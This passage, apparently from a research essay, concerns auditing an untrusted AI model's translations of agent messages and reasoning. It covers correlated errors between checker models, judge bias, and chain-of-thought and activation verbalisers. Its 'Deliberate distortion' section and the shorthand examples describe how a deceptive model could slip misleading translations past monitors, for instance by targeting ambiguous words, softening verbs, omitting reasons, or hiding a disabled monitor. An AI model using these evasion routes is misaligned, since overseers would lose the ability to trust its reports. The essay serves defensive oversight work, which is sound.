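Pali texts deliberately shorten repeated formulas with the marker *pe*, roughly "and so on", and leave the reader to supply the rest. The panel's instructions counted an unexpanded *pe* as a minor error if the meaning was still clear. This rule produced 60 of the 169 minor errors, and unexpanded *pe* also accounted for 11 of the major ones. Without these cases, the minor-error rate among the judged translations falls from 14.0% to 9.1%, while the major-error rate only falls from 14.0% to 13.1%.

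The overseer can reduce these false alarms by having a model mark defects in the source text before anyone translates it, and by telling every translator to keep and note defects instead of repairing them. Software should also check for blank translations. DeepL returned empty answer options in at least one language for 327 of 10,042 everyday scenes, apparently because the options were sentence fragments.

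The overseer should put defective passages in a separate queue rather than drop them. A garbled line can be read in more than one way, and the untrusted model could translate it using the most innocent reading every time.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence

Agreement between two renderings can hide a shared error, so it is weaker evidence than disagreement.

Before the check, 1% of the 10,000 passages are misrendered. Among the flagged passages the share is 12.7%, and among the other 9,433 it is 0.3%, because the check missed 28 misrenderings. A flag multiplies the odds that a passage is misrendered by 0.72 / 0.05 = 14.4, while the absence of a flag divides them by only 0.95 / 0.28 = 3.4. Lowering the false-alarm rate would make each flag stronger evidence of a misrendering, but it would barely change the share of misrenderings among unflagged passages, which depends on how many the check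 misses.

Two translators can also mistranslate the same passage in different ways. GPT-5.5, Claude and Grok all made major errors in a Pali verse about a crow that pecks at a stone and gives up. GPT-5.5 wrote "crow's offspring", Claude "best of crows" and Grok "the wind-swept one", so any comparison would have flagged the verse. The verse about Māra's daughters is more worrying because Claude and Grok made the same error. Both had the daughters promise to bind "you", their father, and both ended with "you will be under our control". If Grok had been the only check on Claude, a comparer would have found no substantive difference to report.

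Neither model was trying to mislead anyone. A suspect model that was trying to could look for places like this, where the misreading that serves its purpose is also the one that other translators tend to make. The catch rate for planted errors may therefore overstate how often deliberate misstatements would be caught.

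## What a partly independent translator adds

A checking translator from another model family still makes some of the suspect model's mistakes, so it catches fewer mistranslations than a fully independent translator would. An overseer who knows how often the two models err together can easily calculate the difference, but nobody seems to have measured this for an untrusted translator. The available figures come from exam questions, AI models that judge other models' answers, and programs that several people or models wrote to the same specification.

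### How a misrendering escapes one checker

A mistranslation can go undetected in two ways. The checking translator may mistranslate the passage in the same way as the suspect model, so that the two English versions agree. Or it may translate the passage differently, but the difference may go unnoticed in the comparison.

Let *c* be the chance that the checker makes the same misreading, and *s* the chance that the comparison catches a real difference. The first route has probability *c*. The second requires the checker to avoid the misreading (probability 1 − *c*) and the comparison to fail (probability 1 − *s*). Then

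escape = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*).

With the invented values *c* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.8, the share of misrenderings that the check misses is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. It catches the other 72%, as in the earlier example of 10,000 passages.

Of every 100 misrenderings, the checker repeats 10 and the comparison misses 18 of the other 90. Halving *c* would lower the escape rate to 24%, while halving the comparison's failures would lower it to 19%. With these figures, the overseer should improve the comparer before looking for a more distant translator. Even a perfect comparer would still miss the 10% that the checker repeats.

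The formula counts a misreading by the checker as a failure only when the suspect model makes the same one. If the suspect model writes "tidy up the log" and the checker writes "delete the minutes", both may be wrong, but the comparison can still flag the passage because the versions differ.

### Adding a second checker

If a second checker has the same *c* and *s* and fails independently of the first, a mistranslation gets past both with probability 0.28 × 0.28, or 7.8%.

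Translators from different families are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose that when the first checker repeats the suspect model's misreading, the second also repeats it 60% of the time. Each checker still repeats 10% of misreadings overall, and the comparison fails independently for each checker.

| Who repeats the misreading | Share of misrenderings | Chance of escaping both checks | Escapes |
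|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both checkers | 6% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Only the first | 4% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Only the second | 4% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Neither | 86% | 4% | 3.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 11.0% |

The overlap raises the escape rate from 7.8% to 11.0%, which is still far below the 28% for one checker.

The assumption about the comparison is less likely to hold. A comparer that accepts "tidy up" as a loose version of "delete" will probably do so again when a second translator also writes "delete". If it overlooks the same differences both times, the escape rate is 6% plus a fifth of the other 94%, or 24.8%, so the second translator helps very little. Using one translator with two independent comparers would lower the escape rate to 13.6%, so an overseer who can add only one more model should consider using it as a second comparer.

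A second checker also raises false alarms. If either checker can flag a passage and their false alarms are independent, the share of sound passages flagged rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. That is about 965 of the 9,900 sound passages, up from 495. The second checker finds 17 to 20 more of the 100 misrenderings and adds about 470 false flags, or roughly 23 to 28 false flags for each extra misrendering. The first checker raised about seven for each one it caught. If both checkers tend to wrongly flag the same awkward sentences, the total stays below 965.

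### Putting a number on the overlap

A more general formula doesn't need to separate misreadings from failed comparisons. Let *m* be the chance that one check misses a misrendering for any reason, and score each check 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The chance that both miss is the average of the two scores multiplied together. For independent checks this is *m*². Otherwise it differs from *m*² by the covariance of the scores, which equals their correlation *r* times *m*(1 − *m*):

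both miss = *m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*).

*r* is the share of an independent second checker's benefit that is lost because both checkers miss some of the same passages. It is 0 when the checks are independent and 1 when they miss exactly the same passages, in which case the second adds nothing. In the example above, *r* is 0.16, so the second checker provides 84% of that benefit. *r* is much lower than the 60% repetition rate because most of the misses come from comparison failures, which the example treats as independent.

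An overseer can estimate *r* by running both checks on misrenderings that people have already confirmed. With 100 of them, the example would give roughly these counts:

| | Second check misses | Second check catches |
|---|---:|---:|
| First check misses | 11 | 17 |
| First check catches | 17 | 55 |

Each check misses 28 and catches 72, so *r* = (11 × 55 − 17 × 17) / (28 × 72) = 0.16.

For *k* checkers whose errors all have the same correlation with one another, statisticians use an effective number:

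effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The effective number of checkers is the number of independent checkers whose average vote would be as steady as the average of the *k* real ones. With *r* = 0.16, two checkers count as 1.7 and ten count as 4.1. The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, about six here, however many checkers the overseer adds. The formula describes votes that someone averages or counts, and it can mislead in an audit that flags a passage on any single disagreement.

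### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority's output. The method relied on the teams making different mistakes. Some advocates also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting every output on which they agreed. An overseer who trusts every unflagged passage likewise assumes that translations are correct when they agree.

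In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such cases if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

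About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases. More than one overlooked that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear on these points and blamed gaps in the students' mathematics. Using students from two universities did not prevent the overlap, since every common fault in their preliminary analysis appeared at both.

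They also suggested that shared faults might be the ones most likely to survive testing. The same could happen when an overseer screens translators on known passages. The screening removes careless translators, and the remaining mistakes may be mostly those that good translators share.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures. Let *θ* be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on that input with probability *θ*². Averaged over all inputs,

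average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The variance is the extra term *r* · *m*(1 − *m*) from the formula above. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. For an audit, *θ* is the chance that a randomly chosen checker misses a particular misrendering. Some misrenderings are surely harder to catch than others, so two checkers chosen at random will miss some of the same ones even if their developers share nothing. An overseer who picks two checkers for their differences might do better than one who picks at random.

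Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation coefficient could capture all this, and a small calculation with two invented sets of misrenderings supports them. In the first set, half the misrenderings are easy to catch, and each checker misses 8% of them. The other half are hard, and each checker misses 48%. In the second set, every checker misses the same 7% or so, and each independently misses about 22% of the rest. In both sets, a single check misses 28% of the misrenderings and *r* is 0.20.

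| Number of checkers | All misses independent | Half easy, half hard | About 7% that every checker misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 5.6% | 8.2% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.03% | 7.2% |

Ten checkers have an effective number of 3.6 in either set, but together they catch nearly all the misrenderings in the first set and miss 7% in the second. An overseer who tested the checkers only in pairs could not tell the two sets apart, so the number of known misrenderings that all the checkers miss is worth recording too.

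In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment, using the original specification but having AI agents write the programs. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Unlike Knight and Leveson, they traced most of the errors to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

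Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, but the rest averaged about 416 failures each. A good average is therefore a poor guide to how one particular group will perform, and an overseer should test the combination of translators that the audit will use.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a broader study of AI-written code, covered 224 problems and twelve models. Groups of three programs achieved 0.43 of the reliability gain they would have had if their failures were independent, and groups of five achieved 0.44. Groups from a single model achieved less than 0.3. The 84% in the translation example looks optimistic beside these figures, although voting on program outputs differs from flagging disagreements.

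### Measured overlap between language models

Researchers often measure overlap by taking the questions that two models both answer wrongly and counting how often they choose the same wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* did this on the largest scale, using one collection of 71 models and another of 349. Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second, after adjustment for accuracy and other traits. Switching to a model from another company therefore removes only a small part of the overlap. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

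*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. Models tend to favour some answer positions, and this alone can make two models agree. Ding allowed for this by calculating how much agreement each model's own distribution of wrong answers would produce. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and measured how often the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option.

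| Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| 71 models (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*) | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*) | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (Ding) | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Ding) | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 (Ding) | 50% | 27% |
| 15 models on Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 87% | 33% |

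Ding's percentages are based on only 12 to 15 shared failures per pair, and the result for Opus could be chance. The 87% may be somewhat too high if it includes questions that only one or two models failed. The 33% given for comparison is the rate for random choices among three wrong options. Still, every observed figure is well above its baseline.

On the legal questions, the majority of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting can't recover the correct answers that the majority missed. An audit can do better, because one dissenting translator is enough to send a passage to a person. But the models split on 205 of the 305 questions, so flagging any dissent would have sent at least two thirds of the questions to review.

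Some of the questions that nearly every model failed depended on a document nobody had supplied, or on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. Translators have the same problem when a passage refers to an earlier message they haven't seen. They all have to guess, and may well guess the same thing. Adding more translators probably wouldn't prevent these shared errors, but giving them more context could prevent some.

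Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* itself. Nine models from seven families decided whether the first sentence in a pair entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither, a task that an audit's comparer may also perform. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of this quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

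In over half of these unanimous errors, the models called a pair contradictory when the annotators did not. In an audit, that mistake would cause false alarms more often than missed mistranslations. People also disagreed on many of the items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But human disagreement explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The passages that people find ambiguous may therefore not be the ones on which models fail together.

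*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found similar correlations among 21 judges. The average was 0.53 for two judges in the same model family and 0.34 for two in different families. Nobody has shown that translators have the same correlations. If they did, two checks that each miss 28% of misrenderings would together miss 18.5% if they came from the same family and 14.7% if they came from different families, compared with 7.8% if they were independent. Choosing another family would therefore help, but the two checks would still be far from independent.

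Asking the same checker again is no substitute for adding a partly independent one. Ding also analysed answers that students on a graduate computer science course had collected from GPT-4.1, with 50 answers per question. In 77% of the cases involving science questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases. Repeated sampling can reveal uncertainty in a model's answers, but it will not expose a misreading that the model makes every time, because the answers will agree.

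### Why "the same wrong answer" is not *r*

The 60% in the table above measures something different from the 60% in the example with two checkers. The table covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it can't give the rate of shared errors that *r* depends on.

The correlation *r* measures how much two models tend to fail on the same questions, not how often they give the same wrong answer. If each question has one tempting mistake, two models whose failures are independent (*r* = 0) could still choose the same wrong answer most of the time when both fail. Models that fail on exactly the same questions (*r* = 1) could give different wrong answers every time.

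For an audit, the agreement rate is one of two factors in *c*. Let *w* be the chance that the checker misreads a passage that the suspect model has misread, and *a* the chance that the misreadings match when both are wrong. Then

*c* = *w* × *a*.

With *a* fixed at 0.6 and *s* at 0.8, the escape rate depends heavily on *w*:

| Chance that the checker also misreads (*w*) | Same misreading (*c*) | Escape rate |
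|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 6% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 15% | 32.0% |
| 50% | 30% | 44.0% |

In Ding's data on hard exam questions, GPT-4.1 got about half of the 46 questions wrong, and each Claude model repeated 6 to 10 of those wrong answers, which puts *c* at roughly 25–40%. For translation, the Pali audit by Metzger and colleagues, where most major errors appeared in only one model's version, suggests a *w* of about 8%, though the audit left many translations unjudged. The 10% in the example is therefore a plausible value of *c* for ordinary translation errors, but the evidence is limited.

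Multiple-choice results may overstate the overlap between translators. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so two models that both err can easily pick the same one, but a translator can get a sentence wrong in dozens of ways. Models may also agree because they favor the same answer positions, a habit with no obvious counterpart in translation. In two small samples, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when Ding shuffled the options, and the models still tended to avoid option D.

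Translating an ambiguous word resembles answering a multiple-choice question, because there are only a few plausible answers. *Sicherung* can mean "backup" or "fuse", so two translators who both get it wrong have probably written the same word, and comparing their translations would not reveal the error. Software can compare multiple-choice answers perfectly, but comparing translations is less reliable, so an audit misses further mistranslations at that step.

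### Similar models judge each other kindly

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of model similarity called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. Plain agreement is a poor measure because two accurate models often agree just by being right. CAPA subtracts the agreement that their accuracy would produce, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

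For each question, the observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. Averaged over *D* questions, this is

observed = (1/*D*) Σ over questions Σ over options *p*₁(option) × *p*₂(option).

Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If every question has *n* options and independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong ones, they would agree by chance at a rate of

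expected = *q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) / (*n* − 1).

When the number of options varies, the full formula averages 1/(*n* − 1) over the questions. CAPA is then

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a positive value means they make similar mistakes. Suppose two translators choose among four possible meanings of a word, and each gives the right one an average probability of 0.8. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is 0.28. An overseer could build such a test from words whose meaning people have already settled, and use it to compare candidate translators.

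Goel and colleagues then tested whether models judge similar models more favourably. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The correlation between a judge's marks and its CAPA similarity to the judged model averaged 0.84. Because similar models might also have been more accurate, the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for the nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

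At least part of this could happen without a preference for familiar writing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used each judge's own answers as the answer key, so when a judge and another model made the same mistake, the judge marked it correct. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves. They also underrated stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong, so an overseer checking a very capable suspect model can expect false alarms.

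Both results matter when choosing a comparer. A comparer that reads the German may misread a sentence the same way the suspect model did and so accept the error, even if the two models come from different families. Goel and colleagues found that the bias extends to similar models outside the judge's own family. A comparer that sees only the two English versions can't make this mistake, but it also can't tell which version is right. It seems sensible to have one model compare the English versions first, and to consult the German only for passages where it finds differences.

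The problem may grow as models improve, even though they make fewer mistakes. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. Similarly, in Manrique and colleagues' legal test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and they don't claim to have shown that it causes the favourable marks.

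### Deliberate distortion

All of these measurements concern honest errors. A model that writes "tidy up" for *löschen* ("delete") in order to mislead has understood the German. A separately trained checker is unlikely to make the same substitution, unless similar training has taught both models to soften such sentences or the source text contains instructions for translating it. For most deliberate distortions, then, *c* should be close to zero, and the escape rate is about 1 − *s*, or 20% in the example. A checker from another family may therefore be better at catching deliberate distortions than mistakes with difficult idioms.

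That holds only if the suspect model distorts passages without regard to the check. A more careful model could distort only ambiguous passages, such as one where *Protokoll* could mean a log or minutes, because an honest checker may well translate them the same way.

An average error rate hides the difference between plain and ambiguous passages. Suppose 90% of honest misrenderings occur in plain passages, where *c* is 0.02, and 10% in ambiguous ones, where *c* is 0.82. The average *c* is 0.1, as before. With *s* at 0.8, 22% of misrenderings escape the check in plain passages and 86% escape it in ambiguous ones. A test on honest errors would give an overall escape rate of 28%, but a model that lied only in ambiguous passages would get 86% of its distortions past the same check.

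The untrusted model could also exploit weaknesses in how the translations are compared. For example, a comparer might catch 95% of dropped negations but only 40% of softened verbs. A model that only softened verbs would then get 60% of its distortions through, even if no checker ever repeated one. Adding translators would barely help, because the same comparer would overlook the same softening each time.

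Training could lead the suspect model to evade the audit even if it had no information about how the audit works. If its developer penalized it whenever the audit flagged a passage, the distortions that remained would tend to be those the audit misses. Overseers therefore have good reason to keep audit results out of the model's training.

To get better figures, the overseer can ask people who read the language to write misleading translations and try to get them past the check. The overseer should then report *c* and *s* separately for ambiguous words, softened verbs, omissions and so on, and plan around the worst category. Each category needs a fair number of attempts, because even if the check catches all 30 attempts in a category, the true escape rate could still be nearly 10%.

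## Passages that only the suspect model can read well

The escape rates given so far assume that the checking translator can read the source text. Sometimes it can't, because it barely knows the language, the agents use code words they agreed on much earlier, or there is no text at all. The overseer then has only the suspect model's translation and must test it in other ways.

### Languages that models read poorly

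*The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) tested models on translation, question answering and other tasks in up to 200 languages. Models scored highest in English and also did well in large European languages such as French and German. They did badly in Swahili despite its many speakers, so a language's number of speakers is a poor guide to whether a checker can read it.

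An overseer could use these scores to shortlist checkers, but not to approve one. The monitor used only ten items for each combination of model, task and language, and a model that answers seven of ten questions correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The results also date from July 2025, and newer models probably read many of these languages better. Google's dedicated translation service beat every general-purpose model in the translation test, so a conventional translation system may be worth trying where chat models struggle.

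A weak checker would do less harm if software could tell when it was wrong. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested such detectors on short questions in five languages. The best ones were small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers as it began to answer. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one (50% is guessing). For questions about capitals, averaged over four models, the results changed as follows relative to English:

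| | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Models' correct answers | −17% | −58% | −64% | −66% |
| AUROC, detector trained in the same language | −5% | −10% | −6% | −11% |
| AUROC, detector trained only in English | −22% | −32% | −30% | −35% |

The last row comes from a slightly different version of the detector. The models did much worse outside English, but the detector's performance dropped only a little when it had training examples in the target language. The drop was larger, about 20%, on exam questions in Bengali. Training one detector on all five languages worked nearly as well as training on the target language alone, so an overseer would need some labelled examples in that language but not a separate detector for it.

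These were short answers to factual questions, not translations. The detectors also seem to pick up a model's uncertainty, and a model that mistranslates on purpose may not be uncertain. They are therefore more useful for finding honest mistakes by the checking translator than for catching deliberate ones by the suspect model. They also work only on models whose internals the overseer can read.

A weak checker can make mistakes even when it is used only for names and numbers. When Datta and colleagues prepared their questions, some translation models turned the company name "Future Shop" into the Hindi for "shop of the future".

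### Shorthand that depends on earlier messages

Suppose an agent writes "k7 cold, skip vf", and the suspect model translates this as "Backup 7 is in cold storage, so skip the verification." A translator checking this may know every ordinary word and still be unable to tell whether "k7" is a backup or a monitor that watches the agents. If it is a monitor, "cold" might mean "switched off".

The agents may have settled the meaning of a term hundreds of messages earlier, so the overseer should search the logs for its first uses and give those messages to the checker. This won't help if the agents never spelled the meaning out, or did so somewhere the overseer has no record of. Code words that look like ordinary English are especially risky, because a checker may translate them without noticing a problem. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack made a similar mistake when they mistook an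 agent's name for a project stage.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* offers a way to measure how readable a model's reasoning is. A grading model gives each chain of thought a legibility score from 0 to 4:

| Score | What the reader finds |
|---:|---|
| 0 | Totally unintelligible, or in a different language from the prompt |
| 1 | Mostly unintelligible, with small pieces that make sense |
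| 2 | Some parts make sense and others don't, or the languages are mixed |
| 3 | Mostly understandable, with occasional difficult phrases |
| 4 | Totally understandable, easy to follow and in the prompt's language |

A second score, for coverage, measures whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. To test the grader, the researchers garbled good chains of thought, for example by encoding them or rewriting them in a fictional language. Legibility scores fell to between 0% and 50% of the maximum, depending on the damage.

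Five models scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility, and none of their chains of thought scored below 2. The models were from 2025, the problems were hard ones that they had solved correctly, and nobody had given them a reason to hide anything. Newer models may score differently. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* cites a 2026 report from OpenAI as evidence that reasoning is becoming harder to monitor as models improve.

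A low legibility score is a good reason to distrust a checker's confident translation. A high score is less informative, because a grader may find a sentence easy to follow and still misunderstand it. For example, "The seventh one is cold, so skip the verification" would probably score well, even though a reader couldn't tell what was cold.

### A model that translates another model's reasoning

In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) proposes that one model could reason in whatever form works best while a separate model translates the reasoning for monitors. The translator would need to run only when the stakes justified it, so the reasoning model could keep its short, efficient format the rest of the time.

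Schulz also suggests that a model might interpret itself. He cites an experimental system that can switch between ordinary words and internal states while it reasons. Its words give some insight into what it is doing at that moment.

Some evidence suggests that a model has an advantage in describing itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* added a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to answer questions about the model's behaviour. On tests for lying, cheating and similar conduct, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907. Two larger outside models trained on the same data reached 0.684 and 0.647, although another outside model that read the transcripts without this training reached 0.828. The experiment covered one model and yes-or-no judgments, so it doesn't show that a model would translate its own shorthand fully and honestly.

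Schulz would train a separate translator using two other models. The first produces the unreadable reasoning and an answer. The translator, which starts as a copy of the first model, rewrites the reasoning in ordinary language. The second is an earlier version of the first, from before it could have learned any private code. It computes the probability of the rewritten reasoning and the answer together, and the translator gets a higher reward when that probability is higher.

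This discourages gibberish and reasoning that leads to a different answer. But a plausible translation can lead to the right answer without matching the original reasoning. If an agent skipped a verification because the monitor was off, the translation "the backup is in cold storage" might explain the decision just as well. Schulz acknowledges that the reward may not capture the first model's actual reasoning, and he leaves open how to tell a faithful translation from a merely plausible one.

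Because the translator starts as a copy, it may also share the first model's tendency to hide something. Starting from the earlier version would reduce that risk, but the translator would lose the copy's knowledge of the code. The proposal is a research plan, and Schulz reports no results for it.

### Internal states that are not text

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have trained models, called verbalisers, to describe these activations in words. Verbalisers are useful, but their descriptions often include made-up details.

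One kind, which Anthropic calls an activation oracle, takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the answers were often too vague to prove wrong, and that the oracles confidently gave made-up details when asked for specifics. Some apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activation and showed nothing about a deeper internal state.

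A second kind writes a free description. Anthropic explains the difficulty with judging one: nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, therefore trained a second model to rebuild the activation from the description, and rewarded descriptions that made this easier. They measured success as

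variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation).

The systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. This is a form of back-translation with a familiar weakness. The describing model and the rebuilding model learn together, so training can reward a false phrase if it helps the rebuilding model find the right numbers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions usually got the theme right but could get the specifics wrong. If a text mentioned a royal dynasty, for example, the description might name a king who did not appear in the text.

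Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, counted such errors in four verbalisers that Anthropic had released. They had a model split each description into separate claims and compare them with the text that had produced the activation. Another model saw only the description and tried to pick the text's true continuation from ten options:

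| Model whose activations were described | Claims the text contradicted or did not support | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A description can be full of false claims and still predict very well what comes next. In one case, the text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but included the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

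When Lek and colleagues trained their own verbalisers, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. A different training signal, in which the second model had to clean up a noisy copy of the activation, slowed this increase but did not directly reward true claims.

The figures in the table may overstate how often the verbalisers were wrong about the activations themselves, because activations can represent something that isn't in the text yet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, and the description of the activations at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", the word the model later used to end the second line. A check against the source text alone would have marked that claim as unsupported.

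### Passages with known meaning

The overseer can mix passages whose meaning is known into the suspect model's work and count how many it gets wrong. For a rare language, a trusted speaker can write these passages once, in advance. For the agents' shorthand, the overseer can stage a situation with known facts, such as switching off monitor 7, and record how the agents describe it. Schulz suggests training a model to replace certain words with others and then checking whether the translator can restore the originals.

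The equivalent test for activations uses a secret word. Researchers train a model to hint at a word without ever saying it, then ask an oracle what the word is. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used this test to compare five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence, since oracles don't supply an estimate. The best method was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one. An overseer could do the same with "cold" by asking a model to score "in cold storage", "switched off" and "not responding", though this would miss any meaning that isn't on the list.

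Planted passages can reveal that the suspect model doesn't know a language or a code. They can also reveal slant, if some contain damaging facts that a slanted model would tend to soften. If a passage's meaning is easy to guess from the surrounding lines, the test will measure guessing.

Planted passages can't show that the model is honest when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected a test without saying so, and fewer signs when they made the inputs more realistic. Planted passages should therefore look like the rest of the log. Even if the model translates 60 of them correctly, its true error rate on such passages could be nearly 5%, and the rate could be higher on passages the overseer didn't think to imitate.

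### Predictions tested against recorded actions

A translation often implies that something happened. If "k7 cold" means that backup 7 is in cold storage, the storage records should show the move. If it means that monitor 7 is off, the monitor's reports should stop. The overseer should write down the prediction before looking at the records. The suspect model should not see what happened next, because it could write a translation to fit it.

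Some predictions would come true whatever the passage meant. To allow for this, Lek and colleagues compared each description with the description of a closely related text that had a different answer. An overseer could adapt their measure by giving a reader model one rendering at a time and asking it which item the agent left unverified:

gain = log [*p*(correct item | this passage's rendering) / *p*(correct item | similar passage's rendering)].

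If the reader gives the correct item a probability of 0.9 with the right rendering and 0.3 with the rendering of a similar note, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. If it gives 0.9 with both renderings, the gain is zero, and the successful prediction is not evidence about the rendering.

Researchers can also test a description of an activation by changing the activation and observing what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of the couplet, changed related words too, and pushed the model's activation in the corresponding direction. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, but it is evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

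Action checks are good at exposing false statements about events but poor at exposing false statements about reasons. "Delete the log" and "delete the log before the auditor sees it" both predict that the log will disappear, so a model could leave out the auditor and still pass. As the high scores in Lek and colleagues' table show, a successful prediction doesn't prove that every detail in a rendering is correct.

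### Repeated terms

Software can list every English translation the suspect model gives for each recurring term. If "cold" appears 40 times and the model translates it as "in cold storage" 36 times and "switched off" four times, a person should look at those four passages. The model should translate the passages in separate sessions, with the same background from the logs but without its earlier translations, because otherwise it can stay consistent just by copying them.

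This check catches careless guesses and meanings invented for a single passage. In descriptions of activations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared for several neighbouring tokens. But some inconsistent translations are correct, because agents can change what a word means or use it in two senses. The check also misses consistent mistranslations. A suspect model that translates "cold" as "in cold storage" all 40 times may have a stable false definition.

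Checking repeated terms against actions makes a false definition harder to sustain, because it has to fit all the relevant records. Once the model has committed to a definition, each use of the word may imply something that those records can confirm or contradict.

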